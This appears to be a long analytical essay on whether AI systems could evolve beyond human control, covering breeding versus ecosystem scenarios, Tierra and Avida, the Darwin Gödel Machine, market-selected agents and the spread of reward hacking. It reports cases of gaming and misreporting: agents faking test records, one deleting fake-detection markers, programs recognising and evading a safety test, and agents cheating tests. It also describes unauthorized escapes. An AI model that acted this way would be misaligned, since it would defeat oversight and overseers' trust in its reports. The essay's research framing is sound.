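An outside assessment also found that AI was speeding up the work. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help explained much of the difference (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative,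 to avoid helping its competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

People at Anthropic still supervise the work and decide which models to release, so Claude remains domesticated in the formal sense. But selection also happens long before a release, when people or AIs choose which experiments to run, which results to pursue, which data to train on and which answers to reward. Suppose an AI reduces 1,000 possible changes to a shortlist of 10, and a person picks one. The person makes the final choice, but the AI has narrowed the options a hundredfold and the person only tenfold. The person is in a similar position to a dog breeder who sees only the puppies that an assistant has already picked.

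Supervision is also getting harder. By Anthropic's figures, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and nobody can read that much more code with the same attention. The Next Web had reported in June that human review was already the bottleneck.

People could miss inherited traits even if they read all the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls more, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different original models. A preference for owls is harmless, but a harmful one might pass from one generation of AI to the next in the same way.

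None of this means that selection at Anthropic has become blind or favours selfish systems, because when Claude chooses, it mostly applies goals that people have set. Human supervision therefore preserves Boudry and Friederich's assumption for large decisions, such as whether to release a model, but less so for the thousands of smaller choices that shape what the model is like.

Anthropic also illustrates Hendrycks's point about competition. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, while his company was developing AI about twice as fast as it had the year before. A company that slowed down alone might fall behind, so this is not necessarily hypocrisy. Anthropic says it expects its measurements would change if companies coordinated their pace.

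The companies have begun to discuss how to do that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomes the discussion and says AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He also notes that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of training, which teaches a model to be helpful and honest. Such a limit could give people more time to supervise AI, but it would not show whether developers were selecting for obedience or for something that resembled it.

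### Obedience and its appearance

Even people with full control can select only for what they observe. Volkswagen sold cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road, so regulators who meant to reward clean engines rewarded engines that passed the test. Hendrycks expects the same problem with AI. People reward answers they believe to be true, so a model can do well by repeating their mistaken beliefs.

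A mild case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and then withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later explained that it had given too much weight to the approval of users in early trials and too little to the doubts of some expert testers. Training produced more agreement because users rewarded it, and this did not require the model to have a hidden plan.

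Boudry and Friederich object that deliberate deception cannot explain where an AI's selfish motives came from, because an AI that hides such motives from its breeders must already have them. This is a fair criticism of any argument that starts with deceptive AI. But selection needs only a few selfish systems to start from, and training could produce those by accident.

Suppose that, of 1,000 AI systems, 900 are obedient, 90 are openly selfish and 10 are selfish but hide it. A test removes the 90 openly selfish systems. The share of selfish systems falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but the test cannot detect any of the selfish systems that remain. If these then leave 10% more copies per generation than the obedient ones, they will make up half the population after about 47 generations, or roughly 12 years at four generations a year.

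Boudry and Friederich doubt that such a build-up could continue for so long without developers noticing and responding. Twelve years is long enough to respond to a visible problem, but more tests of the same kind would not help, because the hidden systems pass them. Developers would need other evidence, such as from inspecting models' inner workings, as Hendrycks recommends, or from records of how systems behave after release.

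Buyers are unlikely to collect that evidence themselves. A shop that uses an AI to answer customers will soon find out if the AI is rude or ignores instructions. But the shop may never find out that the AI misleads customers into spending more, and may not mind if it does. Buyers therefore select fairly well for AIs that obey them, but much less well for AIs that are honest with everyone else.

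## Evolvable AI and the experiments with evolving software

Hendrycks and Boudry agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision, but disagree about how close that is. In April 2026, biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI and robotics researcher Luc Steels took the more worried side, warning in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) that AI able to evolve may soon emerge. Experiments since 1990 support part of the warning, because programs that copy themselves and compete for space readily evolve parasites and cheats that nobody planned. There is less evidence that today's AI is close to evolving this way. AI agents pick up bad behavior from one another, but nobody has yet found a lineage of AI systems evolving outside human control.

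### When AI becomes evolvable

*Evolvable AI* uses its title term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. AI agents can evolve through changes to their written instructions (system prompts), stored notes, tools and sometimes adapters, small files of adjustments that change how a large model behaves, even if the billions of numbers inside the model stay the same. People can copy or alter any of these parts far more cheaply than they can train a leading model.

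Much of this already happens under human control, in what Müller and colleagues call breeder scenarios. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper, mentions AutoML-Zero, which rediscovered core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs built from basic mathematical operations. But in an ecosystem scenario, variants spread because they are good at persisting, taking resources or evading limits, whether or not anybody wants those traits.

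Müller and colleagues consider this threshold more important than human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has only five genes, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. An AI system could likewise do harm without being smarter than people, for instance by copying itself onto so many computers that hospitals and banks could not use them.

The paper identifies two conditions that AI does not yet meet: self-maintenance and open-ended evolution. People still supply the hardware and power, and companies' deployment policies limit open-ended evolution. Those policies could change much faster than AI's reliance on people for hardware and power. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) also casts doubt on whether current trends amount to a major transition, since growing complexity and new forms of teamwork occur in ordinary evolution too.

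### Inheriting what a parent learned or designed

AI agents could pass on improvements that they learn or design, which biological parents cannot do through their genes. Suppose a coding agent discovers that one of its tools fails on very large files. It could record this in the notes that its copies start with, and it could also write a better tool and give them that. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could even predict what it would need to survive, and then find suitable code online.

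Open Forum compares this to bacteria that acquire antibiotic resistance genes from other lineages rather than depending on a lucky mutation of their own. The comparison understates the difference, because a bacterium cannot look for the gene it needs.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. In Darwinian evolution, improvements come only from selection among variants. Lamarckian evolution adds the inheritance of acquired improvements, and agent-directed evolution also lets the system generate and select variants itself. Each kind adapts faster than the one before if learning is effective enough.

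That condition matters because agents can pass on mistakes as easily as discoveries. If a correct note raises a copy's success rate by 2 percentage points and a mistaken one lowers it by 3, inheriting notes helps only when more than 60% of them are correct. Agents that judge their own lessons badly could therefore get worse with each generation, and faster than they would through random mutation.

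### Why incomplete control could favour escape

In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape that control. Antibiotics select for resistance in a similar way, by killing susceptible bacteria and leaving resistant ones to multiply.

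Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running, and one in 10,000 has an inherited change that helps it hide. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. The share of hidden copies rises from 0.01% to about 0.5% after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three. A fourth clean-up would remove only about half of all copies, compared with about 99% for the first.

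Müller and colleagues therefore want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control. Their specific proposals include human approval before a system can deploy itself, reviews of adapters and merged models, licensing, and routine tests that put deceptive systems at a disadvantage.

No one can fully control models that people have already downloaded, but experience in medicine suggests that full control may not be necessary. Doctors suppress HIV with several drugs at once, because a virus that resists one drug usually remains vulnerable to the others. If each of two independent safeguards fails against one copy in 10,000, both fail against only one in 100 million. But this calculation holds only if a system has to get past each safeguard separately and by chance. A system that could study both safeguards and plan around them would be much harder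 to contain.

### Programs that evolved parasites

The American ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, the best-known world of evolving software, in 1990. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and released it into a block of simulated computer memory. Random errors altered some of the copies. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest, but it deleted programs sooner if they made many errors.

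Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Some hosts became resistant, and later hosts used the parasites' processing time to copy themselves. Then programs evolved that could reproduce only by cooperating with similar neighbours, and cheats of 27 instructions exploited them. In other runs, some programs shrank to 22 instructions and copied themselves in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839.

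The programs were selected through competition for memory and processing time, without Ray scoring them or choosing among them. However, he had designed the world in which they competed and could switch it off. The programs could not spread to other machines by themselves, because they ran only on a simulated computer.

In Avida, which other researchers developed a few years later, each program has its own protected memory and can earn extra processing time by performing logical tasks. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that 23 of 50 populations evolved the ability to perform the hardest task when simpler tasks also earned rewards, but none of 50 did when only the hardest task earned one. Selection in Avida thus combined rewards that people chose with competition for space that nobody judged. When later researchers added parasites that stole processing time, the hosts evolved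 more complex functions than they did without parasites.

One Avida experiment showed how evolving programs can evade control. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he had the system test the mutant separately and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then rose again. The programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them, so they passed the test.

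Ofria then made the test's inputs match those of the normal environment. Some programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test and then copying faster outside it. None of them understood that it was being tested. The safeguard removed most fast copiers, and that was enough to favour the ones it missed, as Müller and colleagues would predict. But Ofria's programs could evolve this way only because they were already multiplying without anyone's approval.

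Tierra and Avida both began with a program that people had written to copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and his colleagues began instead with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, in a programming language with ten commands. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program and separated them again, so each string could rewrite itself or its partner.

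In about 40% of the main runs, strings appeared that copied themselves onto their partners, and their descendants took over the pool. Agüera y Arcas told Machine Learning Street Talk that this change from noise to programs happens after a few million interactions. It happened even without random mutations, because the strings' own rewriting supplied enough variation. In a language with only one command, however, the researchers never saw a self-copying program arise, though they could write one by hand.

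No one rewarded copying in this experiment. Strings that overwrote others became common simply by doing so. This is good evidence that selection can begin unintentionally, but weak evidence about AI, because companies build AI deliberately and at great expense.

These worlds also stopped producing much that was new. Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to the worlds rather than to evolution itself, because short programs in simple surroundings soon run out of useful things to evolve. AI agents that can write software and use the internet have far richer surroundings, so Tierra's parasites may be a poor guide to how far agents could evolve.

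### Selection by tests and by prices

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies evolution to coding agents. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code that controls how it works. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own code and tests the new version on programming problems. Agents that score well are more likely to become parents, as are those with few offspring so far, because their descendants may develop in unexpected ways.

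After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on one set of problems and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. The language model never changed, so the gains came from other changes, such as better tools for editing files.

Müller and colleagues treat this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the tests and that no agent reproduced in the wild. He is right that people did the selecting, but a test they chose still rewarded behaviour they did not want. Some agents produced fake records of tests they had never run. When Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that did this less, one earned a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the fakes.

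*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tests with prices. The researchers gave 20 AI agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a rewritten copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the rules or their results, so they could not have planned a strategy.

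The researchers ran two markets ten times each. In one, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent broke even if it was right 80% of the time. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. In both markets, the average agent at the start lost more than 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it by the fifth round.

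| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The last row comes from a control in which agents disappeared at random. Accuracy also rose in this control, by about half as much as in the market with fines. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions tended to improve them even without selection. Without this control, selection might have seemed to explain the whole gain.

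Charging the agents for tokens, but not for errors, made them much less accurate. Working through a sum takes tokens, so instructions to stay silent saved money but ruined the agents' arithmetic. Token use and accuracy are what biologists call correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was usually wrong, but they might not notice a similar decline in legal or medical advice.

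Müller and colleagues fear a more serious correlation, in which selecting AI for intelligence could also make it better at deceiving people and evading control. Breeders did not face this problem when they selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, because neither trait helps the organism escape its owner. Boudry answers that chess programs became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is a weak comparison for agents that send email and write software. His argument that ability does not by itself supply a motive is stronger. Intelligence makes an agent harder to control only if the agent sometimes acts against people's wishes, though the fake test records show that this can happen without anything resembling a desire for freedom.

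| Experiment | What varied | What decided which variants spread |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Self-copying programs | Competition for memory and processing time |
| Avida | Self-copying programs | Competition for space, plus rewards that people chose |
| Computational Life | Strings of random code | Which strings overwrote others |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a fixed model | Mainly scores on tests that people chose |
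| Simulated market | Agents' written instructions | Profit and bankruptcy under prices that people set |

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also acquire traits from one another without reproducing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test could be passed only with a wrong answer. An agent could cheat by writing code that gave that answer, but the instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

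When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the headline figures may not apply to other models.

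Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record no longer marked any work as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

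This is horizontal transmission, since agents acquired a behaviour from contemporaries. It also resembles human culture in that every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote its own code, reconstructing the idea of the cheat much as Sperber's volunteers redrew a star.

The experiment does not show evolution by natural selection. The models' numbers stayed fixed, and cheating did not give an agent more copies or a longer life. One could treat the cheats as the evolving population, because agents imitated some more than others. They copied 48 of 84 cheats written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. But selection would also require those differences to persist and build up from one generation of cheats to the next, which Vaid did not test.

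The habit of cheating also faded quickly in some conditions. When the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat left notes for new agents. New agents with only these notes cheated 39% of the time, little more than the 32% among agents whose predecessor had seen an empty record. The habit lasted better within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem.

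Vaid's results could matter for evolution if developers later trained new models on records of accepted work. A cheat that spread through a team would then appear many times in the training data and might become part of the next model. Vaid leaves open whether that would happen.

### The exchange of July 2026

In July, PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry and a response, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). Boudry thinks the earlier PNAS paper overstated how close uncontrolled evolution is.

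The dispute is partly about who counts as a breeder. Müller and colleagues had argued that where anyone can download and modify a model, copying looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for obedience, but social media platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders who wanted different things. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. If people breed harmful AI, as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes, he blames those people rather than blind evolution.

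Boudry's argument is reassuring about AI systems as a whole but less so about the worst of them, because a single release of a dangerous self-copying system could start an uncontrolled lineage. If 1,000 groups each had a 0.1% chance per year of releasing such a system, the chance of at least one release within a year would be about 63%.

Boudry expects something of the kind to happen eventually, but doubts that it would end civilisation. In a discussion of his essay, he called computer viruses and worms a natural experiment that has been running since the 1980s. Some change their own code, and they have billions of machines to attack, yet neither attackers nor defenders have ever won outright. He expects obedient AI systems to hunt feral ones in the same way.

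This record is evidence that defenders can keep up, but most of the attackers have been people, who write new viruses at human speed. An arms race can also be very expensive without anyone winning. The American government estimated that a single piece of malware, NotPetya, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but it can happen. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked a fungal disease of amphibians to the presumed extinction of 90 species. The fungus could destroy one host species because it survived in others, and a feral AI might likewise not depend on the people it harmed. It would still need working computers and electricity, so for now it would need some people.

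Müller and colleagues answer Boudry's doubts about timing with the precautionary principle. Under this principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think regulators should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that bans can also do harm. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution.

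Their positions on policy are closer than this suggests, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. Such a ban would do little harm, because few people have a legitimate use for these agents. Absolute central control over the copying of AI would do far more harm, as it would probably end the open sharing of models. The precautionary principle is little help in choosing between the two, because its wording in the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures.

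Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding could go wrong even under full human control. People can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. By a standard statistical rule, 10,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that could mean 300 failures daily. Boudry replies, as he and Friederich had before, that breeders managed without understanding genetics. But a company that misjudges a model may have millions of copies with the same flaw, where a breeder would have had one dangerous dog.

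The two sides disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI systems gain leverage over people, which could help them acquire new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation. Boudry says this only looks like deception, because a language model has no interests of its own and its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anybody. He adds that companies retrain models that deceive, so deceiving reduces a model's chances of surviving.

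A person who believes a model's false report may give it access it should not have, whether or not the model has interests. Boudry's claim about future copies is also not true of every system. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, scores influence which agents reproduce, so the agent that earned a perfect score by hiding its fakes had improved its chances of reproducing. Zhang and colleagues caught it by reading its code. Boudry's claim fits ordinary chatbots better, as long as their developers detect deception and train against it.

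Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in tests, but that this ability did not arise through evolution. A reader of Boudry's essay raised a different incident, from the same month as the exchange, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The break-in showed that a leading company could lose control of what its agents did. However, there is no sign that the agents left descendants that inherited their differences, so the break-in did not make them feral.

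### Which observations would settle the dispute

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot enforce the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurements. They propose that developers assess five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can create new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, notes, tools or adapters persist from one copy to the next
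- whether it can change them
- what determines which versions survive
- what it can reach, such as websites, cloud computers or robots

Developers would also keep lineage records of these components, much as breeders keep pedigrees. Rana and Singh would bar systems from renting computing power or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to be able to revoke every variant.

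The proposal is practical, but it sets bans and requirements rather than measured limits. Rana and Singh do not say how much of each property is too much or which combinations matter. Many ordinary office agents already keep notes, revise them and use websites. They become a possible lineage only if the revised notes pass to new agents and affect how many new agents there are.

Lineage records could also reveal gradual changes that tests of single versions miss. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends measuring safety after each accepted update, over a system's whole history and across its descendants. Suppose each update makes a system 1% less likely to refuse a dangerous request. A change that small would probably pass any single test, but after 50 updates the refusal rate would fall by about 40%.

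To show selection, researchers would need to find an inherited trait that made systems leave more copies, and to rule out chance and biased rewriting. The control in the simulated market is a good model for such a test. Boudry's account of breeding would still hold if the trait spread because customers or developers preferred it. But if it spread because the systems that had it were better at obtaining computing power or avoiding deletion, his account would fail for those systems, and the ecosystem scenario would have begun.

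A different comparison would test whether AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more intelligent. Researchers could give models of increasing ability the same safety training and measure how often each disobeyed instructions or hid what it had done. Rates that rose with ability would support Müller and colleagues, while steady or falling rates would support Boudry. The tests would have to change each time, or the models might learn to recognise them, as Ofria's programs did.

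## Humans and AI as a single evolving individual

Müller and colleagues worry about AI that evolves without people. Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, has asked whether people and AI could evolve together as parts of one new individual. The idea is coherent, and a fairly simple law could start the process. But people and AI do not reproduce as a unit today, and depending more on AI would not change that. If they did become one individual, people might well be the subordinate part.

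### What a new individual requires

For a person and an AI system to become one individual in the Darwinian sense, the pair must meet Lewontin's conditions as a unit, by varying, reproducing and passing on its traits. It isn't enough for both partners to reproduce. A shepherd and a sheepdog may work very well together, but their team has no descendants if the shepherd's children don't form new teams with the dog's puppies.

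The hardest condition to meet depends on the kind of union. In a fraternal union, between relatives, it is getting the group to reproduce at all, since any new group will resemble the old one. In an egalitarian union, between unlike partners, it is keeping the same combination together from one generation to the next.

Rainey thinks a fraternal union of people is almost impossible. One society can expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, not to a beehive producing new hives. A government could in principle confine people to closed groups and split the successful ones in two. But members would gain by breaking the rules, so the system would last only while somebody outside the groups enforced it. If one person did all of a group's reproducing, like a queen bee, the group could evolve as a unit, but Rainey calls that "truly horrific".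 He sees far more potential in an egalitarian union with AI.

### Starting a union from outside

The origin of new kinds of individual is hard to explain because natural selection can build complicated ways of reproducing, but acts only on things that already reproduce. Rainey proposes ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings at first supply the properties needed for selection. He imagines a pond where bacteria grow as mats around separate reeds. When a mat grows too heavy, it sinks, and cells from another mat colonise the empty reed. The mats differ, die and leave offspring, even though the bacteria have not evolved a way to reproduce as a group.

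His colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell built a laboratory scaffold for unlike partners. They filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of two bacterial strains, one glowing red and the other green. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using about 100 cells for each. When they chose the survivors at random, every community was green after 35 rounds because green cells grew faster. In another version they kept the communities closest to yellow, the colour of an equal mixture, and yellow communities persisted.

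Rainey expects selection to make such a scaffold unnecessary eventually. For example, suppose one in ten new communities closely resembles its parent, and a mutation that makes red cells interact with green ones raises the figure to one in two. If only the communities that resemble their parents survive each round, the ratio of communities with the mutation to those without it grows fivefold each time, so the mutation could spread from one in 1,000 communities to a majority in five rounds. In theoretical models, interactions of this kind kept new communities resembling their parents even after the scaffold was gone. The experiment did not get that far. It shows that outsiders can hold a partnership together, but not that the partners will evolve to do it themselves.

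### The inherited device

Rainey's thought experiment applies the same method to people. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. AI devices also vary, because they adapt to their users, but they have no offspring. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and required the contents of parents' devices to be copied onto their children's. Each child would then inherit both genes and an AI shaped by the family, without anything having to be added to human DNA.

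Whether AI assistants that encourage large families become more common depends mostly on how each generation gets its assistants. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all women have such an assistant and average 2.2 children, while the other women average 1.8. The table gives the share of encouraging assistants among their descendants under three rules of transmission, if the market always offers equal numbers of both kinds.

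| How children get their assistants | After one generation | After ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| All from the market | 50% | 50% |
| One in five copied from the mother, the rest from the market | 51% | 51% |
| All copied from the mother | 55% | 88% |

Under the first rule, assistants affect how many children people have, but the effect never accumulates. A tool can therefore greatly affect human reproduction without becoming part of what reproduces. Under the last rule, small differences build up, and selection acts on the combination of family and assistant. A law that gave every child an identical assistant would prevent this, because there would be no variation among assistants to select.

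Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, citing mitochondria, which usually come from the mother. If both parents' software competed for space on a child's device, the software best at getting itself copied might win, even if it harmed the child. He notes that weak versions of the rule already exist, as when parents hand down a phone with its apps or share a subscription.

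One objection is that people also pass hammers on to their children. Rainey replies that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, so the two could come to depend on each other much faster. This is a good reason to expect faster change, but it does not show whether a union can form. A more basic difference is that AI can be copied in full for every child. A family farm also passes from parents to children and affects how many children a family can raise, but four heirs cannot each inherit all of it.

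Rainey mainly fears manipulation. Governments, political movements or religious groups could insert material that served their own goals, and later generations would inherit it because the law joined families to their devices.

### One AI for everyone

Rainey developed the idea with Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, in a PNAS opinion article of September 2025. Its opening, quoted by Bownds (2025) in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describes a hypothetical AI that is spread across the world and does not replicate, but works as one system. Economic competition might favour it for its ability to persist and to coordinate people. It would be something like a shared nervous system rather than a separate device for each family.

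In the resulting union, AI would handle information while people supplied energy and did the reproducing. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg regard as early signs. AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave, and they increasingly rely on it to remember things and make decisions. Rainey and Hochberg themselves call the thesis speculative, according to heise's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*

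These signs show growing influence, but they would look much the same if no new individual were forming. A single worldwide system also has no rivals or offspring, so selection has no population to act on. Bownds suggests that different cultures, each combined with its own AI, could compete. That would supply variation, but these combinations would have the problem Nejad Kourki raised about human societies, that they rarely reproduce.

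### Lineages that start inside their hosts

The complex cell began with two microbes that had separate ancestors, whereas people made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore considers how a new individual might form when a lineage produces a component and later absorbs it into its own reproduction. He calls these transitions autogenic, meaning self-generated. Most things that lineages produce never lead to such a transition. Duplicated genes stay inside the organism, and tools and language change how people evolve but still depend on people.

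Most cancers die with the animal they arose in, but a few, called transmissible cancers, have spread to other animals. One tumour passes between dogs when they mate, and all its cells descend from a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread a facial cancer when they bite one another, and some shellfish also have transmissible cancers. These cancers accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection as separate lineages. They show that an organism's own parts can become an independent and harmful population without any merger or plan.

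The route of transmission also matters. The dog tumour reaches new hosts through mating, not birth, so it gains little if its host raises healthy puppies. Commercial AI likewise spreads from companies to customers, so an assistant that discouraged its users from having children might lose no sales for twenty years. If it passed only from parent to child, it would disappear along with those families.

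The comparison with cancer is limited because a cancer cell inherits everything it needs to divide and AI does not. Rogue lineages also don't always remain harmful. In Rainey's work with bacterial mats, some mutant cells exploited the mat without helping to hold it together. Under the right conditions, these mutants became the cells that founded new mats, much as eggs and sperm start new bodies. A rogue lineage can therefore become either a parasite or a means of reproduction, depending partly on how new groups form.

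### Three routes to a union

Rainey's 2026 paper sets out three ways in which people and AI might approach a union.

| Route | Role of the AI | What reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting systems | Persists, improves through updates and changes which people have more children | People |
| 2. Partner lineages | Evolves independently, then forms partnerships with people | People and AI, separately at first |
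| 3. Inherited AI | Passes from parents to children as part of their upbringing | The human–AI pair |

He thinks current language models broadly fit the first route. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, but the models do not reproduce independently. Openly shared models fit less neatly because they have family trees on Hugging Face. But people do the copying, and the models' family trees do not match those of their users.

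On the first route, AI changes the conditions under which people evolve, but there are no human–AI offspring. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems. People's reproductive success would then depend on the AI, but they would not pass the AI on to their offspring.

The second route most resembles the origin of the complex cell. It would require ways to settle conflicts of interest, because each partner could gain at the other's expense. The third route is the inherited device, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The second and third routes could both lead to pairs that reproduce together.

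Rainey has become more cautious since 2023, when he called unions with AI "imminently realizable". *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) stresses that his newer paper only clarifies how people could recognise such a union and does not predict one.

### Slow families and fast companies

Even a strict inheritance law would be hard to apply because AI changes so quickly. If developers released two versions a year and a human generation lasted 25 years, a parent's assistant would be 50 versions out of date by the time a child inherited it. Families could move their stored memories and preferences to each new model. But the developer would still supply most of the assistant's abilities and could change them for every family at once, which would leave few differences between families for selection to act on.

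Selection on families is also slow. In the example with perfect copying, the share of encouraging assistants took 250 years to rise from 50% to 88%. PsyPost's *Smaller brains fewer friends*, which considers how AI might affect human genes, places such changes many generations away. Laws, companies and AI itself would probably change radically before then.

Businesses could form composites much faster. Schönfeldt argues in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that companies seldom reproduce today because training people and transferring an organisation's structure is expensive. If AI agents held most of a company's knowledge, somebody could copy the agents, hire new staff and have a second company much like the first. Companies that did this well would leave more descendants. Rainey makes a similar argument and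 adds that such companies would tend to select and keep workers who complied with the AI's routines.

This largely solves the problem of speed. Franchises already copy manuals and training from one restaurant to the next, and AI could copy far more. But it weakens the claim that people would be part of the new individual, because the company would recruit its workers without reproducing them. Their children would not inherit their jobs, and workers could leave for a rival. In evolutionary terms, workers would be more like a resource the company needs than like the mitochondria in a cell. That could be worse for them, since a company can replace a worker much more easily than a cell can replace its mitochondria.

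### Why dependence is not enough

People have depended on crops such as wheat for thousands of years without forming a single individual with them. Even if humans and AI depended on each other completely, that would not make them reproduce as a unit, although it would give each a stake in the other's survival.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose copies either help people, and so reproduce less, or put all their resources into reproducing. If helpful AI makes humanity richer, every lineage benefits, including those that did not help. Dependence on people is therefore not enough by itself to favour helpful AI.

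Helping can still be an advantage if copies of the same AI fail together and people choose which ones to restore. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a copy that does not help becomes two in an ordinary year, while a copy that helps becomes 1.5 on average. In one year out of ten, all the copies fail, and people restore only those that were helping.

| How often a lineage's copies help | Growth over nine ordinary years and one failure |
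|---|---|
| Never | Extinct |
| 10% of the time | 41-fold |
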